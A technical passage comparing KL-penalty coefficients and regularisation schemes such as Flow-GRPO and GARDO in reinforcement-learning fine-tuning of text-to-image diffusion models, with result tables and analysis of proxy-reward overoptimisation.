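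Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on 512 × 512 images, with ten noisy steps per image in training and forty noise-free steps in evaluation. They used LoRA, so the reference model is the same network with the added weights switched off, and the penalty requires one extra pass through the network at each step.

The penalty doesn't weigh all steps equally. At Flow-GRPO's default noise level of 0.7, with ten evenly spaced steps, the sampler's update rule gives

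KL_t = 0.158 × (1 − t)/t × ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²,

where v_θ and v_ref are the two models' predicted velocities. The same difference in velocity therefore costs 36 times as much at t = 0.2, when the picture is nearly finished, as at t = 0.9, when it is almost pure noise. (By default the last step adds no noise, so it has no KL.) This is the opposite of what Jena and colleagues argued for, since the penalty is weakest at the early steps that settle the composition.

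### What β weighs after the rewards are normalised

Dividing by the group's standard deviation lets one formula serve GenEval, which runs from 0 to 1, and PickScore, whose averages here are above 20. It also changes the meaning of β. Multiplying a prompt's objective by its standard deviation doesn't change which model is best for that prompt, and it turns the objective back into plain reward minus (β × std) times the KL. The price of one nat, in points of the original reward, is therefore β × std. Here it is for three possible groups of 24 GenEval scores at β = 0.04:

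| Scores in the group | Mean | Std | Price of one nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 images at 1, 12 at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 23 images at 1, one at 0 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 12 images at 1, 12 at 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.005 |

Even with β fixed, the raw reward gain needed to offset a given KL divergence shrinks as a prompt's scores bunch together, which usually happens as the model masters the prompt. If all 24 images get the same score, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty acts, pulling the model back toward the reference model.

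These prices are low compared with what the reward offers. Take the earlier pass/fail prompt, on which 20% of the reference model's images are correct. The standard deviation is 0.4, so a nat costs 0.016. Reaching a perfect score takes at least 1.61 nats, which cost 0.026 points for a gain of 0.8. Even if the path KL were ten times as large, the cost would be only 0.26. On this arithmetic, a β of 0.04 should barely reduce accuracy on GenEval, while making it unprofitable for the model to drift in ways that earn no reward. (The arithmetic assumes that the training code measures KL in nats, as the formula does, which is doubtful for reasons given below.)

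### The tuning rule

Liu and colleagues chose β so that the divergence from the reference model stayed small and nearly constant during training. The rule is easy to apply because the training program already calculates the divergence. A developer trains with a trial value of β and plots the KL. The value is too low if the KL climbs throughout the run, and too high if the KL stays near zero while the reward hardly moves. The rule gave 0.04 for GenEval and for text rendering, and 0.01 for PickScore.

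But the rule doesn't specify how small the divergence should be. Each β on the frontier described earlier has its own level of divergence, and a fully trained model would stay at that level. A flat KL curve therefore rules out coefficients too weak to stop the drift, but it doesn't determine which of the stronger ones to use. That choice depends on how much reward and image quality the developer wants, and the rule measures neither.

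### Results with and without the penalty

For each reward, Liu and colleagues trained one model with the chosen β and another with no penalty. They scored all six, along with SD3.5-M, on the DrawBench prompts. DeQA measures technical quality, such as blur and noise. UnifiedReward, like ImageReward, is a model of human preference that takes the prompt into account.

| Training reward | β | Proxy reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
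|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | 0 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | 0.04 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
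| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

GenEval gives the clearest result. Both models reach 0.95, but the unpenalised one loses 1.30 points of DeQA and half of its ImageReward. The penalised model keeps almost all of the reference model's technical quality and gains on both preference scores, perhaps because its pictures now contain what the prompt asked for. Reaching 0.95 therefore didn't require the loss of quality. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which the penalty mainly discourages drift that doesn't raise the reward.

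Text rendering shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The penalty lowers accuracy by 0.01 but prevents a 0.4 drop in DeQA, and ImageReward is 0.95 with the penalty and 0.58 without it. The aesthetic score is slightly below the reference model's in both penalised runs, so some drift remains.

On PickScore, the measured scores give little reason to use a penalty. The unpenalised model has a slightly higher PickScore and a clearly higher aesthetic score, while the other three columns favour the penalised model by small margins. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that without it, the images for a prompt look alike. They show this in pictures, but the table has no measure of diversity. Each score rates one image at a time, so a model that made the same attractive picture on every attempt could score well in every column. The choice of 0.01 for PickScore therefore rests on visual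 judgement, and a diversity measure like the one Jena and colleagues used would have tested it.

In the learning curves, penalised runs improve more slowly at first, but on GenEval they reach the same final accuracy as unpenalised runs. Researchers dispute whether stopping an unpenalised run early would do as well. The table can't settle this because it reports only one checkpoint per run. It also includes only two settings for each reward, too few to show where the chosen β lies on the reward–divergence curve.

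### What later work used

At least four later projects trained on some of the same rewards, and their coefficients range from zero to 0.01.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, object that Flow-GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, even a step that made the image worse. Their method scores each step by how much that step changed the reward. They built it on the Flow-GRPO code and kept the model, the three rewards, the group size and the number of steps. They set β to 0.0004 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.0001 for PickScore.

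Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, replaced Flow-GRPO's sampler, which leaves visible noise in the training images. They left the KL penalty out of most experiments because it slowed training. They kept it for GenEval, where both their sampler and the original got worse or collapsed without it, and settled on a coefficient of 0.001 "after careful tuning".

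*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to FUDOKI, a model that generates each image as 576 discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its steps have no Gaussian noise. Most of the paper's image results use no KL penalty, but a separate comparison on GenEval tests β = 0.01.

*GRPO-Guard* (2026) trained on all three of Flow-GRPO's rewards without a KL penalty. It relied on much tighter clipping than Flow-GRPO, with ε = 0.000002 for most runs and 0.000004 for PickScore, where it found less reward hacking.

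| Work | Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SD3.5-M | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Tong and colleagues | SD3.5-M | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Wang and Yu | SD3.5-M; FLUX.1 for PickScore | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Wan and colleagues | FUDOKI | 0 and 0.01 | – | 0 |
| *GRPO-Guard* | SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups' comparisons with and without a penalty agree better than their coefficients do. Adding a penalty raised Wang and Yu's GenEval accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97 with the original sampler and from 0.94 to 0.97 with theirs. The largest gains came on prompts that assign a different colour to each of two objects, where accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.90 and 0.93 respectively. Wan and colleagues reached 0.93 with and without the penalty after 3,300 training steps, and the penalised model did better on most of the held-out scores. Liu and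 colleagues also found that a penalty at their chosen strength did not reduce GenEval accuracy, so all three groups agree on this point. Each comparison seems to rest on one run per setting, so a gain of 0.02 could be chance.

Wang and Yu's runs without a penalty on PickScore and HPSv2 support Liu and colleagues' worry about preference scores. The reward rose, but Wang and Yu concede that the images often have too much detail, which they regard as reward hacking.

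### Why the coefficients are on different scales

In the GenEval column, Liu and colleagues' β is a hundred times as large as Tong and colleagues', but that doesn't mean the first group constrained its model a hundred times more strongly. Each program calculates the KL term that β multiplies in its own way, and the reward term it is weighed against can differ too.

The formula above normalises rewards by the standard deviation within one prompt's group. An implementation can instead use the standard deviation across a whole batch of prompts. Suppose the scores for an easy prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the whole batch has one of 0.4. Dividing by the batch value makes that prompt's advantages eight times smaller, so the same β penalises KL eight times more strongly relative to the reward.

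**Sum or mean.** The formula averages both the reward term and the penalty over the ten steps, so the averaging cancels. If a program summed the penalty over steps but averaged the reward term, the same β would be ten times as strong. The choice between sum and mean matters even more for the numbers that make up the image. SD3.5-M works on a compressed version of a 512 × 512 image that has 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. The exact log-probability and the exact KL are both sums over all of them, but code often takes means to keep the values manageable. For instance, the *GRPO-Guard* documentation page for verl-omni, a software library for this kind of training, writes the squared gap between two step means as an average, though that gap is measured from the model that drew the images.

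The clipping range suggests that Flow-GRPO's code averages the log-probability. *GRPO-Guard* lists ε = 0.0001 for its Flow-GRPO baseline. This range would stop learning almost immediately if the log-probability were summed. With an averaged one, the total log-probability of a step can change by 65,536 × 0.0001 = 6.6 nats, a reasonable size for an update. If the code also averages the KL, the factor of 65,536 cancels and β keeps its meaning, but if it averages only one of the two, β is off by that factor.

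Programs differ on whether to keep the divisor 2σ² in the per-step KL. verl-omni has an optional setting that divides the gap between the two models' means by the sampler's noise. At Flow-GRPO's default noise level, leaving out the divisor would make the penalty about 10 times smaller halfway through sampling and about 40 times smaller at t = 0.2. With the divisor, how strongly a given β penalizes divergence also depends on the sampler's noise level.

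Wang and Yu removed the divisor from the log-probability because it is close to zero in the last steps, and they report that their method failed to converge when they kept it. They don't give the formula for their penalty, so their coefficient of 0.001 may be weighed against a reward term on a different scale from Liu and colleagues'. Other penalties, such as the velocity anchor, compare predicted velocities instead of step means. With ten even steps, the squared gap between velocities is about 65 times the squared gap between step means, so the matching β would be about 65 times smaller.

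FUDOKI's steps have no Gaussian means to compare, so Wan and colleagues estimate the penalty from r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens, averaged geometrically over the tokens. This expression is zero when r is 1 and about 0.005 when r is 1.1. In the printed formula, r is the ratio between the current model and the one that drew the images. That would limit the size of each update, as clipping does, but not the total distance from the reference model. The paper describes the term as a divergence from the reference model, so the printed formula may be a mistake. Either way, their coefficient of 0.01 is not directly comparable to the 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used for PickScore.

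### The hundredfold gap on the same code

The difference between Liu and colleagues' coefficients and Tong and colleagues' is the hardest to explain, because so little else changed. Tong and colleagues report the same objective and took their main settings from Flow-GRPO, including the default noise level of 0.7, so the noise level is an unlikely explanation. They compute advantages prompt by prompt "to maximize performance", but this would not explain their smaller β. If the original code had pooled the spread across prompts, Flow-GRPO's advantages would have been smaller on average, so switching to per-prompt advantages would call for a larger β. They say only that they chose β to balance fast convergence against reward hacking, following another GRPO method for image generators.

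There are two reasons to suspect a change of units rather than a much weaker penalty. First, both coefficients fell by a factor of 100, from 0.04 to 0.0004 and from 0.01 to 0.0001, and separate tuning for each task would be unlikely to preserve the four-to-one ratio. Second, Wang and Yu, who also started from the Flow-GRPO code, arrived at 0.001 for GenEval, which is much closer to 0.0004 than to 0.04, and found that the penalty made a large difference.

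No single convention accounts for a factor of exactly 100. Switching from step means to velocities comes closest, with a factor of about 65. Summing over ten steps instead of averaging gives a factor of 10, and the other factor of 10 would have to come from elsewhere, such as the step length in the KL's divisor. Neither paper describes any of these changes.

Tong and colleagues retrained Flow-GRPO at their own coefficients, and their results give mixed evidence on how strong their penalty was. SD3.5-M itself has a DeQA of 3.83 in their table and 4.07 in Liu and colleagues', so only changes from each paper's own starting point are comparable, not absolute scores.

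| Change in DeQA from SD3.5-M | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, β = 0 | −1.30 | −0.41 |
| Liu and colleagues, β = 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Tong and colleagues, β = 0.0004 | +0.03 | −0.37 |

On GenEval, the model trained at 0.0004 looks like a penalised model. On text rendering, it lost nearly as much technical quality as Liu and colleagues' unpenalised model, and its aesthetic score fell by a similar amount (0.29 against 0.26). But its ImageReward rose, whereas the unpenalised model's fell. Its text accuracy also rose further, from 0.45 to 0.96, so it may have trained for longer. The most likely explanation is that most of the gap between the coefficients comes from different units, and that the penalty was also somewhat weaker, at least for text rendering.

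The code version also matters, because Liu and colleagues have kept changing their public repository. They added new image models in August 2025, then reworked a faster variant and added Wang and Yu's sampler that October. Two groups that both say they used the Flow-GRPO code can therefore be running different programs. The loss code and settings files from each group's runs would show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues' rule transfers to a new run better than any of their numbers, because it adjusts β to the divergence the program measures.

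## Whether a stronger penalty only slows training

Liu and colleagues deny that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping, which means halting an unpenalised run before the damage begins, and their tuning rule depends on this claim. If they are right, the sweep over β is worth the extra compute. Otherwise, a developer can train once without a penalty, save checkpoints along the way and keep the best one.

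### The language-model experiment

The case that a stronger penalty only slows training comes from work on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true quality of a model's answers changes as training raises a proxy reward. Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its rating is called the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on 90,000 of them. The gold score was the held-out metric and, unlike any held-out metric for images, it was the true reward by construction.

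They then trained language models on the proxies with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that clips each update much as GRPO does. Without a penalty, the KL from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

gold(d) = d · (u − w · ln d),

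where u and w are constants estimated from the runs. The slope is zero at d = exp(u/w − 1), which is where the gold score peaks. Larger proxy models had a smaller w and nearly the same u, so training could push further against them before the gold score turned down.

All of those runs had a KL coefficient of zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient, using a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Under the stronger penalties, the KL levelled off instead of growing, and the gold score levelled off at the value the unpenalised run had reached at the same KL. Runs at all the coefficients followed one curve of gold score against KL. Gao and colleagues call the penalty's effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping".

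At a given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised runs, as expected from the theory of the frontier, but their gold score was no higher. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores, and Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, which slows its drift from the initial model. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why. *GRPO-Guard* uses the same kind of limit for image models, replacing the penalty with much tighter clipping.

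Even if early stopping and a KL penalty give the same gold scores, they differ in how easy they are to use. When the KL grows with the square of the number of steps, stopping 10% too late raises it by 21%, whereas the KL of a penalised run that has levelled off stays the same with further training.

### One curve in one plot, two in the other

Gao and colleagues' claim is about the gold score plotted against KL, but most of the image evidence comes from comparing models at the same proxy reward. The two plots can give opposite impressions of the same runs.

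Suppose an image has two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, and the proxy reward is the mean of the first. Moving the means to m₁ and m₂ gives a KL of (m₁² + m₂²)/2. A penalised run moves only m₁, because moving m₂ adds KL without raising the reward. Without the penalty, m₂ can drift too; suppose it moves three-quarters as far as m₁. At 2 nats, the penalised model has m₁ = 2, while the unpenalised one has m₁ = 1.6 and m₂ = 1.2. Here the penalty raises the proxy reward at a given KL, as it did for the language models.

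Now assume that the held-out score depends only on the KL. Let its gain over the reference model be √(2·KL) − KL/4, which peaks at 8 nats. (All these figures are invented.)

| Proxy reward | KL without penalty | Held-out gain without penalty | KL with penalty | Held-out gain with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.72 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 1.88 | 8.0 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 28.1 | 0.47 | 18.0 | 1.50 |

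At equal reward, the penalty appears to hurt slightly early in training and help a lot later. Yet all six models lie on one curve of held-out score against KL, and an unpenalised run stopped at 8 nats also reaches the best possible held-out gain of 2.00. So a penalty can protect quality at equal reward even if Gao and colleagues are right that the held-out score depends only on the KL.

The reverse pairing is harder to defend. It would require runs with and without a penalty to have the same held-out score at the same KL and also at the same proxy reward. Once the held-out score is falling steadily, each score corresponds to one KL, so runs with equal proxy reward would also have equal KL. The penalty would therefore have to leave the curve of proxy reward against KL unchanged, but in the language-model runs the penalty changed it.

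In the example, early stopping also gives up some proxy reward. At 8 nats, the unpenalised model has a proxy reward of 3.2 and the penalised one has 4. This difference had no value for Gao and colleagues, because their proxy only imitated the gold score. GenEval accuracy, however, measures something that people want from a picture, and the held-out metrics cover the rest. If two image models have the same quality and one draws the right number of dogs more reliably, that one is better. A penalty can therefore be worth having for such a reward even when the held-out scores fall on a single curve.

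### Image models at the same reward

Liu and colleagues' two GenEval models, which both score 0.95, allow this kind of comparison. The penalised model kept nearly all of its technical quality and the other did not, as in the last row of the example. The unpenalised model may have reached 0.95 early and kept drifting, since its accuracy had little room left to rise, but we can't tell from one checkpoint per run.

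Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, saw no such protection. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SD3.5-M with PPO and a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image so that each denoising step can be credited separately. Each run lasted 300 iterations. For GenEval on SD3.5-M, each iteration used 3,840 images. An image earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise, and the GenEval score rose from 0.20 to 0.98.

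When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the pictures had the right objects but simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed qualitatively similar hacking when they reached comparable rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes the timescale of training. They report this in a few sentences, with no coefficient, curve or held-out score, so it is an observation by eye and hard to weigh against Liu and colleagues' table. In their runs, adding a human-preference reward to GenEval gave richer scenes and delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. They still recommend early stopping as a safeguard.

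*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence because it scores checkpoints throughout training. It also uses a network that predicts the final reward from a noisy image, but it passes the network's gradient straight into the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and trains only the last 10 of 50 denoising steps. At each step it draws the next noisy image from both the fine-tuned model and the reference model, and penalises the squared gap between the two draws with weight η. On average, this gap is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² plus a constant from the random noise. The constant has no gradient, so η acts like a KL coefficient of 2σ_t²η at step t. A fixed η therefore gives a weaker KL penalty in the final steps, where σ_t is small.

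| Training reward | Values of η in the sweep | η in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0, 20, 50, 100 | 100 |
| PickScore | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| ImageReward | 0, 1, 5, 20 | 20 |

Dai and colleagues show that, over the course of training, a higher η kept the images closer to the reference model's, as measured by FID, and slowed the rise in reward in proportion. This held for all three rewards. The curves would look the same if η only slowed training, so we can't tell from the sweep whether it does anything more.

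Their comparison of checkpoints comes closer to testing this. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, with and without the penalty, and scored each on HPSv2, the held-out metric, and on FID from the reference model. As the reward increased, the penalised models stayed closest to the reference model. They also reached the highest HPSv2 scores, at moderate rewards, while methods without a penalty went on to high rewards, often with much lower HPSv2 scores. The damage was worst when they trained with the aesthetic predictor as the reward, which ignores the prompt, and used only 45 animal prompts.

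The second result is evidence that the penalty does more than slow training. If it only slowed training, the penalised and unpenalised runs should have about the same best HPSv2 score, since a developer can stop the unpenalised run at its best checkpoint. But Dai and colleagues used a single chosen η for each reward. The horizontal distance is also rough, because they computed FID for each prompt from 10 images for the aesthetic predictor and 5 for the other two rewards, far too few for a reliable estimate.

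### A sweep on Z-Image

In *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the coefficient on a newer model, Z-Image, at 512 × 512 pixels. Their training follows DiffusionNFT, which does not need the probabilities of denoising steps. It mixes finished images from the current model with fresh noise, then shifts the predicted velocity towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones. They added a KL term with weight λ and tried 0.0001 (their default), 0.001 and 0.01. They used four training rewards in the sweep: GenEval, PickScore, HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2), and a sum of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score.

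Each table cell gives the values for λ = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 in that order, but the DeQA column omits the middle one. DPG measures how closely an image follows its prompt. Sharpness is the variance of an edge filter's output, which is low for smooth or blurry images.

| Training reward | Proxy reward | Sharpness | DeQA | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 / 0.953 / 0.952 | 208 / 108 / 331 | 3.24 / 3.17 | 79.8 / 82.7 / 83.3 |
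| PickScore | 0.842 / 0.842 / 0.830 | 229 / 240 / 443 | 3.71 / 3.47 | 82.8 / 82.0 / 82.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 / 0.373 / 0.350 | 928 / 943 / 875 | 4.05 / 3.38 | 80.4 / 82.1 / 82.8 |
| Sum of three | 1.456 / 1.456 / 1.407 | 755 / 692 / 954 | 3.87 / 3.51 | 85.8 / 85.7 / 85.7 |

Zheng and colleagues find no consistent benefit from a stronger penalty, and their results support this. For the three preference-based rewards, raising λ from its lowest to its highest value reduced the gain over the reference model by 9% to 17%. Sharpness recovered a little with two of them and fell with HPSv2.1, and DeQA fell every time. On GenEval, the stronger penalty came with a higher proxy reward, better fidelity and more sharpness, which slower training alone would not produce. But the sharpness scores of 208, 108 and 331 vary so erratically that much of the difference may be variation between runs. The sweep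 has no run at λ = 0 and no record of the KL each model reached, so these models can't be placed on a plot of held-out score against KL.

The reference model probably explains the drop in DeQA. Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Zheng and colleagues train and sample without it, which gives Z-Image a DeQA of 3.02 and a GenEval score of 0.26, compared with 3.92 and 0.67 at a guidance scale of 5. All of the fine-tuned models had better DeQA scores than the unguided network, so a stronger penalty lowered their scores by pulling them towards it. The unguided network has a sharpness of 1,064, higher than any of the fine-tuned models, and the stronger penalty raised sharpness in three of the four settings. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval experiment, unpenalised training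 lowered DeQA far below the reference model's, so pulling the model towards the reference improved DeQA.

This may also account for part of the disagreement with Liang and colleagues, who disabled guidance as well. Their SD3.5-M began at 0.20 on GenEval, whereas Liu and colleagues' began at 0.63. Neither group tested this by running the comparison with a guided reference model. Zheng and colleagues found that training with the default penalty harmed SD3.5-M less than Z-Image, so the choice of generator matters too.

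Another of their experiments bears on whether the KL alone can determine quality. They took a model trained on GenEval for 360 steps and, at each of 30 denoising steps, rotated its correction, the difference between its predicted velocity and the reference model's. They kept the correction's length and set its direction at a fixed angle, between 0° and 180°, from the direction in which guidance would push. The per-step KL depends only on the length, so at any given noisy image all the rotated versions have the same per-step KL. Turning the correction towards guidance made the pictures sharper and more faithful to the prompt, while turning it away soon ruined them. The reward was highest for the original direction, which averaged 93.5° from guidance, almost perpendicular to it.

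Models at the same distance from the reference model can thus differ greatly in quality. Gao and colleagues make a similar point when they advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods, since a model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. Their one-curve result covers only the models that one algorithm produces at different coefficients. If changing β changes only the length of the correction, not its direction, the curve can hold for those models and fail for all others.

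### Pooling the checkpoints

The claims about images could be settled with one experiment:

1. Train the same generator on the same reward at several coefficients, including zero, with at least three random seeds for each. Keep every other setting fixed, and continue the unpenalised runs until the held-out scores have clearly fallen.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals in every run.
3. Measure each checkpoint's path KL from the reference model in the same way, with one sampler, one noise level, one number of steps and one set of prompts.
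4. Score the same checkpoints on the proxy reward and on several held-out metrics, with at least one measure of diversity among them.
5. Plot held-out score against KL for all the checkpoints together, with a colour for each coefficient.

If the colours differ no more than the seeds do, the penalty has the same effect on that metric as early stopping. If the penalised checkpoints lie higher at the same KL, the penalty does more than early stopping would. The result can differ between metrics. For example, a penalty might preserve the variety of images for a prompt but not improve sharpness.

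In image generators, unlike in text models, some changes raise the path KL without altering the finished images, and an unpenalised run may accumulate more of them. Its early-stopped checkpoints would then sit further to the right at the same quality, which would make them look better than they are on the falling part of the curve. Repeating the plot with a distance between finished images, such as FID from a few thousand samples, would show whether this matters.

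Dai and colleagues already have the data for a first attempt. They scored their checkpoints on both HPSv2 and FID, so they could plot one score against the other without the reward. If the penalised and unpenalised checkpoints formed a single falling curve, their results would agree with Gao and colleagues'. The full experiment is also feasible for a small model. Each of their runs takes about half an hour on eight H800 GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours, so five coefficients with three seeds each would need about 60 GPU-hours of training, plus the measurements.

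Even with a single curve, β could still matter for some rewards. With a preference score such as PickScore, which approximates the same judgement as the held-out metrics, a developer could drop the penalty and choose a checkpoint by its held-out scores. With GenEval or text rendering, the developer would also need the plot of proxy reward against KL. If the penalised runs reach higher accuracy at the same KL, as the language models reached higher proxy scores, the penalty improves accuracy without lowering quality, and early stopping can't produce the same gain.

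## GARDO: penalising suspect images and resetting the reference

All the penalties so far pull every training image back towards one fixed model. GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization) penalises only suspect images, resets the reference model during training, and changes how much credit each image earns. It builds on Flow-GRPO, whose objective is a normalised reward minus β times the per-step KL, and keeps the same generator (SD3.5-M), ten sampling steps and 24 images per prompt.

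### The case against a uniform penalty

GARDO first argues that the reference model is weak. SD3.5-M scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.58 on text rendering, and given a prompt for ten objects, it draws ten about 1% of the time. A uniform penalty protects these failures along with the model's good lighting and anatomy.

The second complaint is about the later stages of training. GARDO argues that the KL penalty eventually dominates the loss and stops exploration. The KL is quadratic in the gap between the two models, so its pull grows in proportion to the gap, while the push from the reward doesn't grow and fades as the model masters its prompts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same effect in language models, where the KL term took over the loss and the updates dwindled.

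This stalling is expected, though, because the reward and the KL penalty balance at the optimum for the chosen β. Objecting to it means wanting more reward than that β allows. One answer is to lower β, for instance by a rule tied to each image's reward. GARDO instead keeps β at 0.04 and changes the rest of the penalty.

### The gate

The gate looks for images that the proxy reward rates much higher than other reward models do. For each prompt, the program does the following:

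1. It ranks the 24 images by the proxy reward.
2. It ranks them again under two auxiliary reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.
3. It subtracts each image's mean auxiliary rank from its proxy rank. GARDO's developers call the result the image's uncertainty, U.
4. It applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest U, about 10% of the group. The rest train on reward alone.

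Here is an invented group of five, where rank 5 is the best:

| Image | Proxy rank | Aesthetic rank | ImageReward rank | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1.0 |

Image A is the suspect image because it has the best proxy score but low scores from the other two models. It keeps its reward, so training still makes it more likely, but the penalty now holds the model near the reference along A's denoising path. All 24 images start from the same noise, so the early part of A's path is close to the other images' paths, and the penalty there restrains the model for the whole group.

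During training, the program raises the penalised share by a tenth when the batch's average U exceeds every value from the last 20 epochs, and cuts it by a tenth when the average falls below them all. But the ranks in a group add up to the same total under any reward model, so U averages zero unless tied scores change that total. That may be why the share stayed near 10% throughout. Ties also matter for GenEval, because the proxy can't rank the images when all 24 pass. If tied images share a rank, the gate then picks the ones the auxiliary models score lowest.

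Gating also makes the total penalty much smaller. If suspect images have roughly average KL, a β of 0.04 on a tenth of the images gives about the same total penalty as a β of 0.004 on all of them. The fixed-penalty baseline in the same experiments used 0.01, more than twice that. So a GARDO run may learn faster than the baseline because the penalty falls on the right images, or because there is less of it. A uniform run at 0.004, or a run at 0.04 on a random tenth of the images, would separate the two explanations, but GARDO's results tables include neither.

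### The reset and the diversity weight

The second change is to replace the reference model with a copy of the current model during training, whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001 or after 100 gradient steps at most. A run of 2,000 steps therefore resets the reference at least about 20 times. If the code averages the KL over the image's 65,536 numbers, as the clipping range suggests for Flow-GRPO, the threshold is about 6.6 nats per denoising step.

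Under Liu and colleagues' tuning rule, a rising KL is a sign that β is too small, whereas in GARDO it triggers a reset of the reference, which returns the measured divergence to zero.

The last change rewards variety. A recognition network, DINOv3, turns each image into a list of features, which the program uses to measure the cosine distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the group. It then multiplies every positive advantage by that distance. If two images have equal positive advantages and distances of 0.05 and 0.20, the second gets four times as much credit. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gets no credit for being unusual.

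GARDO also recommends leaving out Flow-GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by a tiny spread exaggerates meaningless differences. On its own, this change helped a little in unpenalised GenEval training, raising the score on HPSv3, a recent model of human preference, from 6.73 to 6.91. The reference model scored 9.70.

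### Results at equal numbers of steps

The main experiments trained models on text rendering for 600 steps and on GenEval for 2,000, then scored each model on DrawBench. In the tables below, diversity is the average cosine distance between the DINOv3 features of images made for the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100. The fixed-penalty runs leave out the standard deviation.

| Text rendering, 600 steps | Proxy reward | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
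|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, before training | 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Fixed β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity weight | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

| GenEval, 2,000 steps | Proxy reward | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
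|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Fixed β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weight | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO clearly beats training without a penalty. It reaches the same GenEval accuracy and recovers most of the 2.97 HPSv3 points that unpenalised training lost. The gate and the reset together recover 1.88 points, and the diversity weight adds another 0.66. Neither table has a run with the gate alone or the reset alone, so their separate contributions are unknown.

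GARDO's advantage over a fixed penalty is less clear. Its developers conclude that GARDO learns quickly while protecting against reward hacking, whereas a fixed penalty protects the model but lowers proxy reward by more than ten points. On GenEval, though, the fixed-penalty model scores higher than GARDO on HPSv3 (10.17 against 9.27) and PickScore. It also improves on the reference model on both metrics, while GARDO ends slightly below the reference. GARDO leads on proxy reward, CLIP score and diversity.

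### Three of the held-out scores are not held out

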